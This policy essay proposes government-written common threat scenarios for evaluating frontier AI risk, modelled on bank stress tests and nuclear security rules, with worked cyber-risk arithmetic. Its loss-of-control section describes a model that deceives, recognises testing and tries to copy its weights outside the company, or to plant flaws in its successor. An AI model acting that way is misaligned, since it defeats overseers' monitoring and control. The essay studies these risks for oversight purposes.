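Each plant sends its results to the EPA at least every five years, and the agency can audit the submission or inspect the site. A plant has lighter duties if its worst-case cloud would not reach homes or other public places and it has had no recent accident that seriously harmed people or the environment outside the plant. Other plants must also describe at least one accident that is more likely than the worst case. They choose this accident themselves and can take their alarms and valves into account. Federal law restricts public access to some of the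 worst-case details.

The plant does not have to estimate how likely the worst case is, and the EPA sets no distance beyond which the plant must close. This makes the calculation simple but limits what it can show. A badly run plant with a small tank can report a shorter distance than a well-run plant with a large one. The official worst case also assumes only one vessel fails, so an accident involving several tanks could be worse.

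### Nuclear stations

An AI misuse scenario involves an intelligent attacker, which nuclear security rules deal with more directly than any of the financial tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a power station must be able to defeat. The public version describes attackers who are well trained and willing to die, may have help from an insider, and may use explosives, vehicle bombs or a cyberattack. It omits their number and exact weapons, which are secret but known to the operators who have to plan against them.

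The operator designs its own defences. At least once every three years, the commission oversees a staged attack in which mock attackers with simulated weapons try to reach and "destroy" equipment that keeps the reactor safe. If they succeed, the operator must promptly correct the weakness rather than just argue in writing that the guards would have won.

In the AI version of a staged attack, hired experts would try to get past a developer's safeguards using the resources specified in the scenario. The developer would still produce the estimate, but its claims about the safeguards would have to hold up under this test.

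The design basis threat also marks where the company's responsibility ends. Federal rules don't require a nuclear operator to build defences against an attack by an enemy state, which is the government's job. Threat scenarios for AI would need a similar limit. It may be unreasonable to expect a company to protect its model's weights from the best foreign intelligence services without help, but if the scenarios leave those services out, somebody else has to take responsibility for defending against them.

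Companies can influence a threat scenario even when it is secret. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had revised its scenario for nuclear plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Commission staff had dropped some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The auditors found the process generally logical, but said such changes made it look as if the scenario depended on what the industry thought it could feasibly defend against.

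### The money behind the 2009 test

Judge argues that the 2009 bank test was credible partly because the government could handle bad results. Regulators hesitate to run any public exercise that might reveal a weak bank unless they can contain the panic that could follow. In 2009 Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue a bank that failed the test and couldn't raise money elsewhere. The Fed could therefore write a realistic scenario and publish the results.

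Very little of that money went to the ten banks, out of 19, that needed more capital. Tarullo reports that nine of the ten raised it from investors. The tenth, GMAC, the former financing arm of General Motors, took its money from a separate fund for the car industry. The Treasury had made its terms unattractive, which encouraged banks to try investors first.

Besides the $700 billion, the support included federal guarantees for bank funding and help from the Fed, according to a 2025 speech reposted as InsuranceNewsNet's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Nobody can say how well the test would have worked with only one of these. Judge's argument depends only on the weaker claim that an official who can't deal with a bad result has a reason not to look for one.

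A large fund to rescue AI developers would not make their models less dangerous. A bank that is $5 billion short becomes safer when it gets $5 billion, but a model that can help build a weapon stays just as dangerous when its developer has more money. The AI equivalent of a bank rescue fund would have to be a way of containing the danger, ready before the evaluation results came in.

Part of this could be a legal power to delay a release or restrict a model already in use. The regulator would also need an option short of a ban, such as letting a developer serve a small number of vetted customers under close monitoring. That would cost the developer a lot of revenue without ruining it, much as the Treasury's money let banks fail a stress test and survive, though on unpleasant terms. None of this would help if the developer had already published the model's weights, since it couldn't take back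 the copies.

The closest equivalent to the $700 billion would probably be money for defending against attacks, which could pay for finding and repairing flaws in widely used software, or for stockpiling medicines and protective equipment. If one developer's model can carry out a dangerous attack, another's may soon be able to as well, so stopping the first release would only give people more time to prepare. The American testing centre's budget of $10 million would cover little of the cost of these defences.

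### Where the comparison fails

A bank stress test measures harm to the bank itself, so the bank's owners have at least some selfish interest in an accurate answer. An AI developer's owners may have much less, because AI threat scenarios describe harm to other people, and the developer could remain financially healthy even after the worst of them. In this respect AI developers are more like chemical plant operators, whose accidents can also harm people outside the company.

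Banks also use one unit, capital, to measure the loss in the scenario, the minimum they must meet and the amount they have to raise if they fall short. The harms in AI scenarios include deaths, stolen data and loss of control over a model. Even if a regulator converted all of them into dollars, a developer could not work out from the total how much monitoring to add.

Banking also has a firmer starting point. The Fed and the EBA begin with balance sheets drawn up under established accounting rules, and a chemical plant's operator knows the size of its largest tank. There are no comparable accounts of what an AI model can do, and the measured result depends far more on the tester's skill than a bank's loan total depends on the accountant's. GPT-4 Turbo's score on software flaws, for example, rose about fourteenfold when other researchers tested it.

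Bank tests are also slow. The Fed proposed its 2026 scenarios in October 2025, finalised them in February with few changes (Federal Reserve, 2026), and published the test results in June, eight months after the proposal. A frontier developer might release a new model in that time, so an AI regulator would need scenarios it could reuse on each new model without repeating the whole process.

The most serious gap is in the record of past losses. Banks know how many borrowers defaulted in earlier recessions, and insurers have long records of storms. Their models can still be badly wrong, as mortgage models were in 2008, but their predictions can be compared with what happened. Touzet and colleagues name the lack of historical data as one source of the deep uncertainty about AI risk. There are no past cases of catastrophic harm from AI to show what a given test score means in practice.

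Chemical and nuclear regulators don't need such a record because they don't ask for a probability. Under the EPA's rule, the plant's operator assumes that the tank has already failed, and the nuclear operator assumes that the attackers have arrived. Touzet and colleagues looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine fixed requirements like these with estimates of probability. An AI regulator could do the same. It could ask for a full estimate of expected harm from ransomware, where there are at least records of past attacks. For an engineered pandemic, it might ask only whether the model gives useful help with each difficult step and whether its safeguards hold when experts try to break them.

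## Writing a scenario that every developer can use

A common scenario is useful only if two developers who read it separately would build much the same test. Bank supervisors achieve this by specifying numbers. In the Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025), gas prices rise by 300%, world trade falls by 20%, the British economy shrinks by 5% and unemployment reaches 8.5%, so a bank can't substitute a milder recession. If an AI regulator wrote only that "a skilled group attacks critical infrastructure", each developer could still choose almost every detail that matters.

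Companies' own descriptions of attackers are often vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions in twelve developers' safety policies. One of the fullest is Magic's, which describes a malicious undergraduate-level computer scientist with three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft's policy mentions a "low-skilled actor" without defining low skill, and five of the twelve don't describe a cyber attacker at all. Zhang points out that when companies picture different attackers, they measure uplift from different starting points.

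### What the scenario has to fix

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field (such as biology or hacking), organisation, equipment and premises, money, and time. Each attribute has four or five grades, and an attacker can be strong on one and weak on another. A microbiology graduate who works alone for months with almost no money mostly needs help with planning, while a gang with plenty of money but only a week needs facts about its target. If a policy called both of them "moderately capable", a tester wouldn't see this difference and might build the wrong test for one of them.

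A developer that chooses the attacker in its own scenario can get a low uplift result by picking either a novice who would fail whatever model they used or an expert who would succeed without one.

The grades alone won't prevent this. Zhang did not test whether two teams given the same grades would build similar tests, and the worked examples suggest they might not. Zhang gives the graduate the grade for people who run AI models on their own equipment, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chat services. Zhang also gives the gang the grade for infrastructure it controls, but the gang rents its servers. A government that used the scheme should write a plain one-sentence description beside each grade and say whether the grade or the description counts if they conflict.

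The attacker's money and time determine how hard the testers should try. A group with enough of both can let a model attempt the same step a hundred times and keep the one success. Zhang bases the money grades on what attackers have actually spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in today's money, and the nerve gas programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. If the scenario leaves the budget blank, a developer can run a low-budget test and report that the attack failed. Results on the 32-step network improved a great deal with more computing, so the budget could easily determine whether the attack succeeds in the test.

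The scenario must also specify whether the attacker uses the public product, a restricted version for vetted customers, a stolen copy of the weights, or weights published by the developer. Otherwise, a developer would probably test the public product and leave theft to its security team. The type of access also affects whether safeguards should be on or off during testing. Users can remove the refusals from a model with published weights, so testing it with safeguards on would be misleading. For other models, the developer should report results both with and without safeguards, much as a chemical plant reports one accident with its alarms and another without them.

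The tools a model has and the defences it faces can change its score even when the model stays the same. A model connected to security software can do far more than the same model in a chat window. A network that nobody is watching is easier to take over than one whose staff notice the intruder and respond.

The comparison without AI is easy to overlook. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices using several leading AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices using ordinary internet search. The ratio would probably have been smaller if the comparison group had used an older model that anyone could download. A developer that picks the comparison can therefore lower its measured uplift by comparing its model with a rival's latest release. If every company did this, each new model would seem to add very little, while attackers became much more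 capable over a few years.

Attackers' use of AI is also making it harder to observe what they could do without it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of 22 experts, says the only way to measure uplift may eventually be to recruit people and give some of them no model.

The last two fields are the period over which the developer counts harm and the unit it uses. The period is separate from the attacker's own deadline. For example, a gang may need two months for one attack, while the developer counts every such attack in the year after release. If companies choose the period and unit themselves, one can report deaths over five years and another dollar losses over three months, and nobody can compare the two.

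### A specimen: an attack on a water company

The scenario below is invented, and it leaves out how to carry out the attack because a developer doesn't need that from the government. A real scenario would need figures from people who run water systems.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Five criminals with an informal leader. They have broken into office networks before and know only the basics of industrial equipment. They can build automated tools around an AI model but can't retrain one. |
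| Money | $100,000, including all AI and computing costs |
| Time for the attack | 60 days, including preparation |
| Access to the model | Version A: paid public accounts. Version B: a copy of the weights |
| Tools | Security software that anyone can buy, and rented servers. No insider and no secret software flaws bought from others |
| Target | A fictional company that supplies 400,000 people, represented by a simulated network that the government gives to every developer |
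| Defences | Typical for a company of that size. Staff watch the network during working hours and can run the pumps by hand. |
| Safeguards | Version A: as released. Version B: removed by someone else |
| Comparison | The same group with no AI model, and with the best open-weight model available on a date the government sets |
| Period for counting harm | 12 months from release |
| Unit of harm | Person-days without safe water, with deaths and repair costs reported separately. An attack succeeds if at least 100,000 people lose supply for two days. |

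Each developer would run versions A and B with its own model. The two comparison runs don't involve that model, so the government could pay one team to do them once and give every developer the figures. This would save money and give all the developers the same baseline.

The developer still decides how to prompt the model, how to divide the work among several copies and which tools to connect, as long as the whole effort stays within the $100,000 and the 60 days. To turn test results into a risk estimate, it must also estimate how many such gangs exist and how often each step of an attack would succeed outside the simulation.

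If the government had left the defences unspecified, one developer might have built a network that nobody watches and reported that its model succeeds in 60% of attempts. Another might have added a night shift to watch the network and reported 10%. Readers couldn't have told whether the difference came from the models or the defences.

The weakest entry is probably the unit of harm. A simulated network can show that an intruder reached the pump controls, but not how long people would go without water. The water regulator would have to supply a method for estimating the length of the outage from the access gained, or each developer would invent its own.

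### How severe to make it

The Bank of England calls its scenario a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but coherent disaster, and stresses that it isn't a forecast. An AI scenario should also describe an unlikely disaster, but the attacker shouldn't be as powerful as possible. A foreign intelligence service could probably disrupt a small water company without any help, so a test with that attacker would find almost no uplift. The test is most informative when the attacker would usually fail without the model but might succeed with it.

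Nobody knows in advance exactly at what level of attacker skill a model starts to make a difference. To find out, a government could describe the same attack by three groups, from a pair of amateurs to a well-funded professional team, and ask each developer to report results for all three. The scenario would also stay useful for longer, because the amateurs may still fail with a model's help even when the professionals always succeed with it.

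Regulators and companies will argue about how severe a scenario should be even when they have good records. The Bank Policy Institute's *Stress Testing* (2024), from a trade group for large American banks, objects that the Federal Reserve's scenarios are always worse than the average of the severe recessions since the Second World War, and sometimes worse than all of them. An AI regulator has no comparable record of past disasters. It could base the level of harm on a legal definition of catastrophe and the attacker on intelligence about real groups, which would at least give both sides a shared basis for the argument.

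Scenarios also tend to become less severe after a few years without a crisis. *Stress Testing* (Feldberg, 2024), a former Federal Reserve analyst's testimony to Congress, describes how the people who remember a crisis leave their jobs and the industry regains its influence. The Fed partly guards against this by requiring unemployment in its scenario to reach at least 10%, however low it was at the start. An AI regulator could similarly set minimum values for the attacker's money, time and skill, and publish its reasons whenever it lowers one.

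### Who should write it

No single agency knows enough to write the water scenario. An intelligence agency or the police can describe the gang, and the water regulator can describe a typical company's defences. A technical body such as the American testing centre would know which tools a gang could realistically connect to a model. Jackson and colleagues found that experts in a field such as hacking often don't understand how AI changes it, and that AI experts often don't understand the field, so the drafting team needs both.

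Developers should be consulted because they may notice that an entry can't be tested or that officials have missed a way of using the product. But they would benefit if the scenario assumed a weaker attacker, and changes made at their request could look as suspect as those that followed the nuclear industry's objections. A reasonable rule would let developers comment in writing on any entry, require that the comments be published where security allows, and let only the intelligence agency decide how strong the attacker is.

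Most of the result could be public. Zhang's grades describe an attacker's abilities without naming any group, so an agency could publish the grades and keep the evidence behind them secret. The British government already publishes a national risk register, which Touzet and colleagues cite because it scores threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one scale of likelihood and impact. The exceptions would be details of real targets' weaknesses and scenarios about hostile states, where even the grades might reveal what an agency knows.

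### When to renew it

The Bank of England now runs its full test every other year. In the years between, it expects to use lighter exercises, some of them desk-based analyses by its own staff, possibly with several scenarios. Two years would be a long gap between AI tests, because a new model could make the water scenario too easy within months.

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop didn't agree on how often to update, but they generally agreed that new evidence should prompt a change and that a fixed calendar wasn't enough. The evidence might be a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the discovery that an important assumption is wrong. To make such discoveries easier to act on, the agency could keep a list of the scenario's assumptions, with the evidence for each. For example, the water scenario assumes that criminal gangs know little about industrial equipment. If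 police arrested a gang that employed a former water engineer, the agency would know which entry to change.

If the scenario changes too often, nobody can tell whether results changed because a model became more dangerous or because the test is different. When the agency does change the scenario, it could ask developers to run the old and new versions side by side once, so that readers can compare results from before and after the change.

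The law should leave room for these changes. Feldberg cites three Federal Reserve economists who partly blame publication rules for the outdated stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The regulator had to publish every detail, so a material change would have taken a lot of administrative work. An AI law could require the agency to write scenarios and consult on them, but leave the entries out of the statute.

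### Loss of control and automated AI research

The first entry in the water scenario describes criminals, but in a loss-of-control scenario the attacker is the model itself. A government can't write the model's skill and intentions into the scenario, because the purpose of the test is to measure them.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents a scenario of this kind to examine how well the US government would cope. In the scenario, an AI model makes a company's research two or three times faster, and the next model makes it ten times faster. Fearing its competitors, the company lets the new model do much of the research. The model becomes better at hacking and deception and can tell when someone is testing it. The safety team worries that it will soon be able to copy itself to an outside data centre.

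In their scenario, Wasil and colleagues specify the model's abilities, the developer's culture, the public mood and how much officials know. This is enough for a government to rehearse its response, which was the purpose. To run a test, a developer would also need details such as what the model has permission to do and for how long. Wasil and colleagues don't give the scenario a probability, and they argue that a threat only has to be plausible to be worth preparing for.

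The government can avoid the problem of intentions by assuming them, as nuclear regulators assume that the attackers have arrived. It would tell every developer to suppose that its model is trying to copy its own weights to an outside computer. It would also set the other fields of the scenario. For example, the model might have the same permissions as the company's most trusted AI agents, with 1,000 copies running for 30 days, and it would succeed if a working copy stayed outside the company's control for a day before anyone noticed. The developer would instruct the model to try this in a sealed replica of its systems, then report how often it succeeded and how quickly monitoring caught it.

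Here the target has to differ between developers, because each developer controls its own monitoring and security, which determine much of the risk. The water company must be the same for everyone because developers have no control over real water companies' defences.

This test seems feasible, but it can't show how likely a model is to attempt an escape. A model following an instruction may also try less hard, or more clumsily, than one acting on its own goal, particularly if it recognises that it is being tested.

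Automated AI research is harder to put into a common scenario because there is no agreed measure of it. "Ten times faster" could mean ten times as many experiments, the same discovery in a tenth of the time, or the same output from a tenth of the staff. These can differ widely because research depends on computing power as well as staff. A government could give every developer the same research problem and the same computing power, then compare a team that has the developer's model with a team that doesn't. That would measure how much the model helps with one problem, but not how much faster the whole company is moving, which also depends on its private tools and how much computing power it owns.

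Faster research causes harm only through what it produces or because people stop checking it. A common scenario could therefore describe a situation and ask what the developer would do. For example, the scenario could say that a model has written nearly all of the company's research code for three months, and that staff have read one in fifty of its changes. The developer would then explain whether the model could have planted a flaw in its successor, and how anyone would find out. The answers would show which companies have a plan, but they wouldn't give a regulator numbers for ranking the companies.

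Writers of loss-of-control scenarios also lack a shared vocabulary. Writers of cybersecurity scenarios can borrow from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for loss of control or for biological and chemical weapons, but a weapons scenario can still start with an attacker whose skill and money a government can describe.

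### The danger of a shared blind spot

The main objection to common scenarios is that every company will look for danger in the same places. Jackson and colleagues point out that any set of scenarios covers only part of the possible harm, so the resulting estimates may be lower bounds. When companies choose their own scenarios, one may notice a danger the others have missed. With a common list, they could all miss the same danger, and their low estimates would look like agreement that the risk is low.

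The main scenario in the Fed's 2023 stress test was a recession with falling interest rates. Rates were actually rising quickly, and the rise caused the losses that sank Silicon Valley Bank. That bank wasn't in the 2023 test, but the banks that were in it weren't tested against rising rates either. Feldberg wants several scenarios for this reason, and said in 2024 that the structure of the Fed's main scenario had changed little in a decade.

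The Bank of England's 2024 exercise shows how a regulator can write scenarios that every firm can use. Its two scenarios had the same fall in GDP, the same unemployment and the same fall in house prices, but the Bank's interest rate rose to 9% in one and fell to 0.1% in the other. Using both would have revealed whether a bank had prepared only for low interest rates.

Adding scenarios doesn't guarantee a better answer, because even the right scenario can produce the wrong result if the model used to calculate its effects is poor. Feldberg accepts that a test with rising interest rates might not have made Silicon Valley Bank hold more capital, because the calculation would also have credited the bank with higher interest income.

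The Bank Policy Institute defends a recession scenario that changes little from year to year. It argues that recessions hurt ordinary banks in much the same way, through unemployment and falling prices, whatever causes them. A scenario that varied a lot would force banks to hold extra capital in case the next year's scenario changed unexpectedly, and their customers would pay for it. The institute also suggests that the Fed could use several scenarios, or average the results of the past few years.

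This defence applies better to AI when the dangers are similar. It has some force within cybersecurity, where Jackson and colleagues expect a model that is good at writing malicious software to be good at avoiding detection too, so one or two well-chosen attacks may stand in for many. It fails across categories, because testing a model on an attack on a water company shows very little about whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The complaint about cost also partly applies to AI. A developer may need months to build a test, and changing the scenario completely every year would waste much of that work.

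Several scenarios can also amount to one scenario at different levels of severity. The opinion piece *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, named after the Fed's annual test, describes a 2017 study of the two recession scenarios the Fed used at the time, one worse than the other. The study found a "nearly perfect linear relationship" between the loan losses in the two, so the second scenario added almost no information about those losses. An AI regulator that wrote three attacks on three kinds of company network might have the same problem. The regulator could check past results, and if the score on one scenario reliably predicts the score on another, it should replace one of them.

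A greater concern, according to the same piece, is that banks will copy the Fed's models and let their own deteriorate. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, called this a "model monoculture" in 2013. Since 2019, most American banks have not had to run their own version of the test. An AI developer could similarly become very good at the government's simulated water company and stop employing people to think about other threats.

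### Requiring scenarios from developers

The natural remedy is for the government to set several scenarios and require each developer to add at least one of its own. Insurers at Lloyd's already do this. According to A&O Shearman's *BoE publishes two new stress test scenarios*, the Bank of England tells banks to treat its published scenarios as a starting point and makes them responsible for writing others that challenge their own business. The Bank's reason is that no single scenario suits firms with very different risks. AI developers' risks also differ. One developer may sell mainly to programmers, another may publish its weights, and a third may run thousands of agents inside its own network.

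A developer could meet the requirement with a scenario it knows it will pass. A reverse stress test makes this harder because the regulator specifies the disaster and the developer has to work out how it could happen. For its 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk, the European Central Bank asked banks which events could cut their capital ratio by three percentage points. An AI regulator might ask a developer how its model could make it possible for someone to cut off a million people's water for a week. The developer would work backward to identify the attacker, what access they had and which safeguards failed, then test the step that seems most likely. Jackson and colleagues describe an existing AI risk assessment method that includes this backward tracing.

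A developer could still answer that it can think of no plausible route. The regulator could then compare this with the other companies' answers. If four of them had found a route through a feature that this developer also offers, the regulator could ask it to look again. A route that appears in several answers is also a good candidate for the next common scenario. Regulators can keep unpublished variants of the common scenarios as a further check on companies that prepare only for the published ones.

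A developer that answers honestly may expose itself to legal trouble. If it describes in detail how its model could cut off a city's water, and it doesn't yet have a fix, anyone who later sues it could use that description as evidence. Participants in the workshop suggested legal protection for companies that disclose such scenarios in good faith. The protection would need a limit, such as a deadline for dealing with the danger. Otherwise, a company could report a serious weakness and then leave it in place.

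## Turning test results into a risk estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps for getting from test scores to a risk estimate:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider danger.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the steps of an attack and the damage from a success.
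3. Estimate those quantities for attackers without AI.
4. Choose measurements, such as benchmark scores, that bear on each quantity.
5. Ask experts how a model with given scores would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total harm.

With common scenarios, the government does step 1, and it could also do step 3 once for everybody.

### The arithmetic

In symbols, the expected-harm formula that Anterola and colleagues use is:

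expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is attempts a year, P the chance of success and h the average harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the result with the model and the result without it:

added harm = (N with AI × P with AI × h with AI) − (N without × P without × h without)

If a developer has several types of attack to consider, it adds up the differences.

The figures below are invented. They describe a scenario in which criminals break into medium-sized companies, copy and lock their files, and demand payment.

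| | Without AI | With the model, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 1.5% |
| Successful attacks | 10 | 18 |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $36 million |

The model adds $16 million a year. The extra attempts alone would add $4 million, and the higher success rate alone $10 million. The other $2 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

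### Testing each step

Suppose the attack has five steps: getting in, gaining administrator privileges, spreading to other machines, copying files and extorting the company. All five must succeed, so the developer multiplies their probabilities. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. At 70% per step, it succeeds 16.8% of the time. If the true rate is 70% per step but the developer's tests show 60%, the developer will report less than half the true overall figure. The effect is just as strong at the low success rates in the table, where raising each step from about 40% to 43% raises the overall rate from 1% to 1.5%.

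Each step's probability has to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. A developer that tests the steps separately and multiplies the average success rates can get the overall rate badly wrong. For example, an attack might have five steps, with half the attackers succeeding at each step 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The average for each step is 60%, which gives an overall rate of 7.8% when multiplied across the five steps. The true rate is about 30%, because the skilled half completes all five steps about 59% of the time.

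Some steps can be completed by more than one route. For example, an attacker might get in by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q), where p and q are the chances for each route. Two routes that each work 40% of the time give a 64% chance of getting in, so leaving one out would understate the risk the model poses.

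For each step, the developer needs a relevant test that other researchers trust and that current models can't already pass almost perfectly. Good tests soon become too easy. In late 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) based part of its cyber estimates on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The best model it considered had solved 55% of them. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled Cybench out because models were scoring about 93%. The earlier estimates were still of some use because they included one for a model that solves every puzzle, but Cybench can't distinguish between two models that both do so.

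### Drawing out what the model can do

At this stage the developer tests a version of the model without refusals, using everything the scenario allows the attacker, and must decide how many attempts to count. A model that finds a working way in on 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent. The repeated-attempt rate is a fair measure for work an attacker can do in private, such as writing malicious software and testing it on a copy of the target's system. It overstates the attacker's chances inside a real network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm. The developer should report single-attempt and repeated-attempt results separately and say which it used for each step.

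Results on the 32-step network show no point at which more computing stops improving the score, so a team can't use a plateau to decide when to stop testing, as it can in many other kinds of testing. The developer should therefore publish scores at several computing budgets so that readers can see the trend.

### The 32-step cyber range

The 32-step network, a cyber range (practice network) used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, measures a whole attack at once, which avoids multiplying separate steps. Anterola and colleagues collected these results from AISI's evaluations and an OpenAI system card:

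| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (at a tenth of the budget) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The trend is steep, but the individual success rates are imprecise. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten attempts in an earlier AISI evaluation, and chance alone could explain the difference. Anterola and colleagues put the success rate of the 2025 and February 2026 models below 5%, but ten failures in a row are compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. A developer would need about 90 attempts to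 measure a rate near 60% to within ten percentage points.

The average number of steps can also mislead. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview averaged the same number, yet Mythos Preview finished three times as often.

Real attackers face conditions that this range leaves out. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on several simulated networks and found that they often missed less obvious ways in, gave different results on repeated runs and triggered traps set by defenders. It concluded in June that existing systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers", but that conclusion may not hold for models released since. Before using a range score as P, a developer needs a way to adjust it for the difference between the range and a real company.

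### Asking experts

At present that adjustment comes mostly from expert judgement. Murray and colleagues ask cybersecurity experts to imagine that a benchmark task is the hardest a model can reliably do. The experts then estimate the probability that a criminal group with that model would succeed at one step of the attack. They repeat the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve from test score to probability of success.

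Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again in private. This procedure, called the IDEA protocol, is meant to reduce overconfidence and keep the experts from following the most forceful speaker.

In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, of whom nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round for a single ransomware scenario. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious ceiling. One expert's estimate was a third of the no-AI baseline, which suggests the expert had overlooked it. The disagreement about quantities strengthens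 the case for the government to provide common figures.

Because the process takes weeks or months, the researchers also had an AI model play the part of five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. A developer could save a lot of money this way but would need to check the model's estimates against human ones, particularly if the model was its own.

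Nobody yet knows how accurate the human estimates are. To check the baseline figures, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one person checking figures for attacks without AI, where there are records to draw on.

### Adding the safeguards

The $16 million in the example is the estimated harm if nothing stops criminals from using the model. To estimate the risk from the model as released, the developer has to work out how much of that harm its safeguards would prevent.

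Anterola and colleagues do this with a multiplier, set at 1 for ordinary public access:

multiplier = A × C × T × D + L

A is the share of attackers who can get access, C is how much of the model's ability they can still use, T is how fast they can work, D is the chance that monitoring misses them, and L covers leaks such as theft of the model. The same formula can be used to compare harm with safeguards off and on. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of the criminals get an account and that the other three factors are each 50%. Multiplying the four factors gives 0.1, and adding 0.05 for leaks gives 0.15, so the added harm falls from $16 million to $2.4 million. Leaks account for a third of what remains, and better filters would not reduce that third.

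The developer should estimate these factors by having people try to defeat the safeguards, because simple refusal rates can be misleading. If a model answers 1 in 20 harmful requests, a criminal who tries 20 phrasings of a request has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent.

### Stating the uncertainty

The developer should give a range along with the $16 million estimate. Suppose it believes that AI-assisted criminals would make between 1,050 and 1,500 attempts a year, that between 1.1% and 2.5% would succeed, and that each success would cost between $1 million and $4 million. The added harm is then about $1.6 million with every input at its lowest and $110 million with every input at its highest.

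Both extremes are unlikely if the inputs vary independently. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer randomly picks a value for each input from its range, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often the harm exceeds any given amount. The developer could then report, for example, the middle result and the range that contains 90% of the results.

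Murray and colleagues acknowledge two ways their method can underestimate the risk. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, so they can miss a rare attack that does enormous damage. If the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, every estimate based on those tests will be too low at once. Treating the inputs as independent hides this shared error, because it assumes that overestimates in some inputs will often offset underestimates in others.

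### A trial run for cyber

Anterola and colleagues applied their formula to all cybercrime, assuming a model as capable as Mythos Preview with ordinary public access. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this total among ten types of attack, then guessed how many more attempts AI would cause and how often those would succeed.

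| Type of attacker | Harm without AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled (phishing, common malware) | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| More organised (business fraud, ransomware against small firms) | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Skilled groups attacking large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite and state-level | $90 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

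The paper warns against basing release decisions on these illustrative inputs without independent checks. Its figures for the ten types of attack were chosen to add up to $500 billion, so the breakdown is not separate evidence for that total.

They are confident only that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. They take that figure as a rough reference point from California's law, where it applies to a single incident. Even if cybercrime without AI costs only $100 billion, the added harm would be $13.6 billion. This check changes the baseline but keeps the same guesses about how many extra attacks AI would cause, a number nobody has measured.

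The cyber range has little influence on the total because it supplies the success rate only for skilled groups attacking large companies. For a model that never completed the range, the method would still give about $50 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and other common crime. Anterola and colleagues expect defenders' use of AI to help most against these crimes, but the calculation leaves that help out. If it prevented three-quarters of the added harm from them, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

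The calculation also leaves out any harm from existing criminals succeeding more often with the model's help, which the general formula would count. It multiplies only the extra attempts by the new success rate. In the invented example, this method would give $6 million instead of $16 million. If existing criminals in the first three rows of the table had the same success rates as the new ones, the total would be about $164 billion.

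The inputs for attacks on large companies conflict. Results from the range suggest a success rate of 60%. Multiplying separate estimates for each step gives 8.4%, well below the 50% that the calculation assumes for criminals without AI. Anterola and colleagues note the sevenfold gap between 60% and 8.4% but do not resolve it. The gap may be partly because they took the step estimates from a study of ransomware attacks on smaller companies.

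A regulator couldn't use the $67.9 billion estimate to decide whether to allow a release. But because the paper publishes every input, readers can find these problems and calculate how much each one matters.

### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but stopped before producing a numerical estimate. In cybersecurity, a developer can compare its estimates with breach reports and insurance claims. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no record of how many people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they harm. Experts can estimate these figures, but nobody can check the estimates against past attacks.

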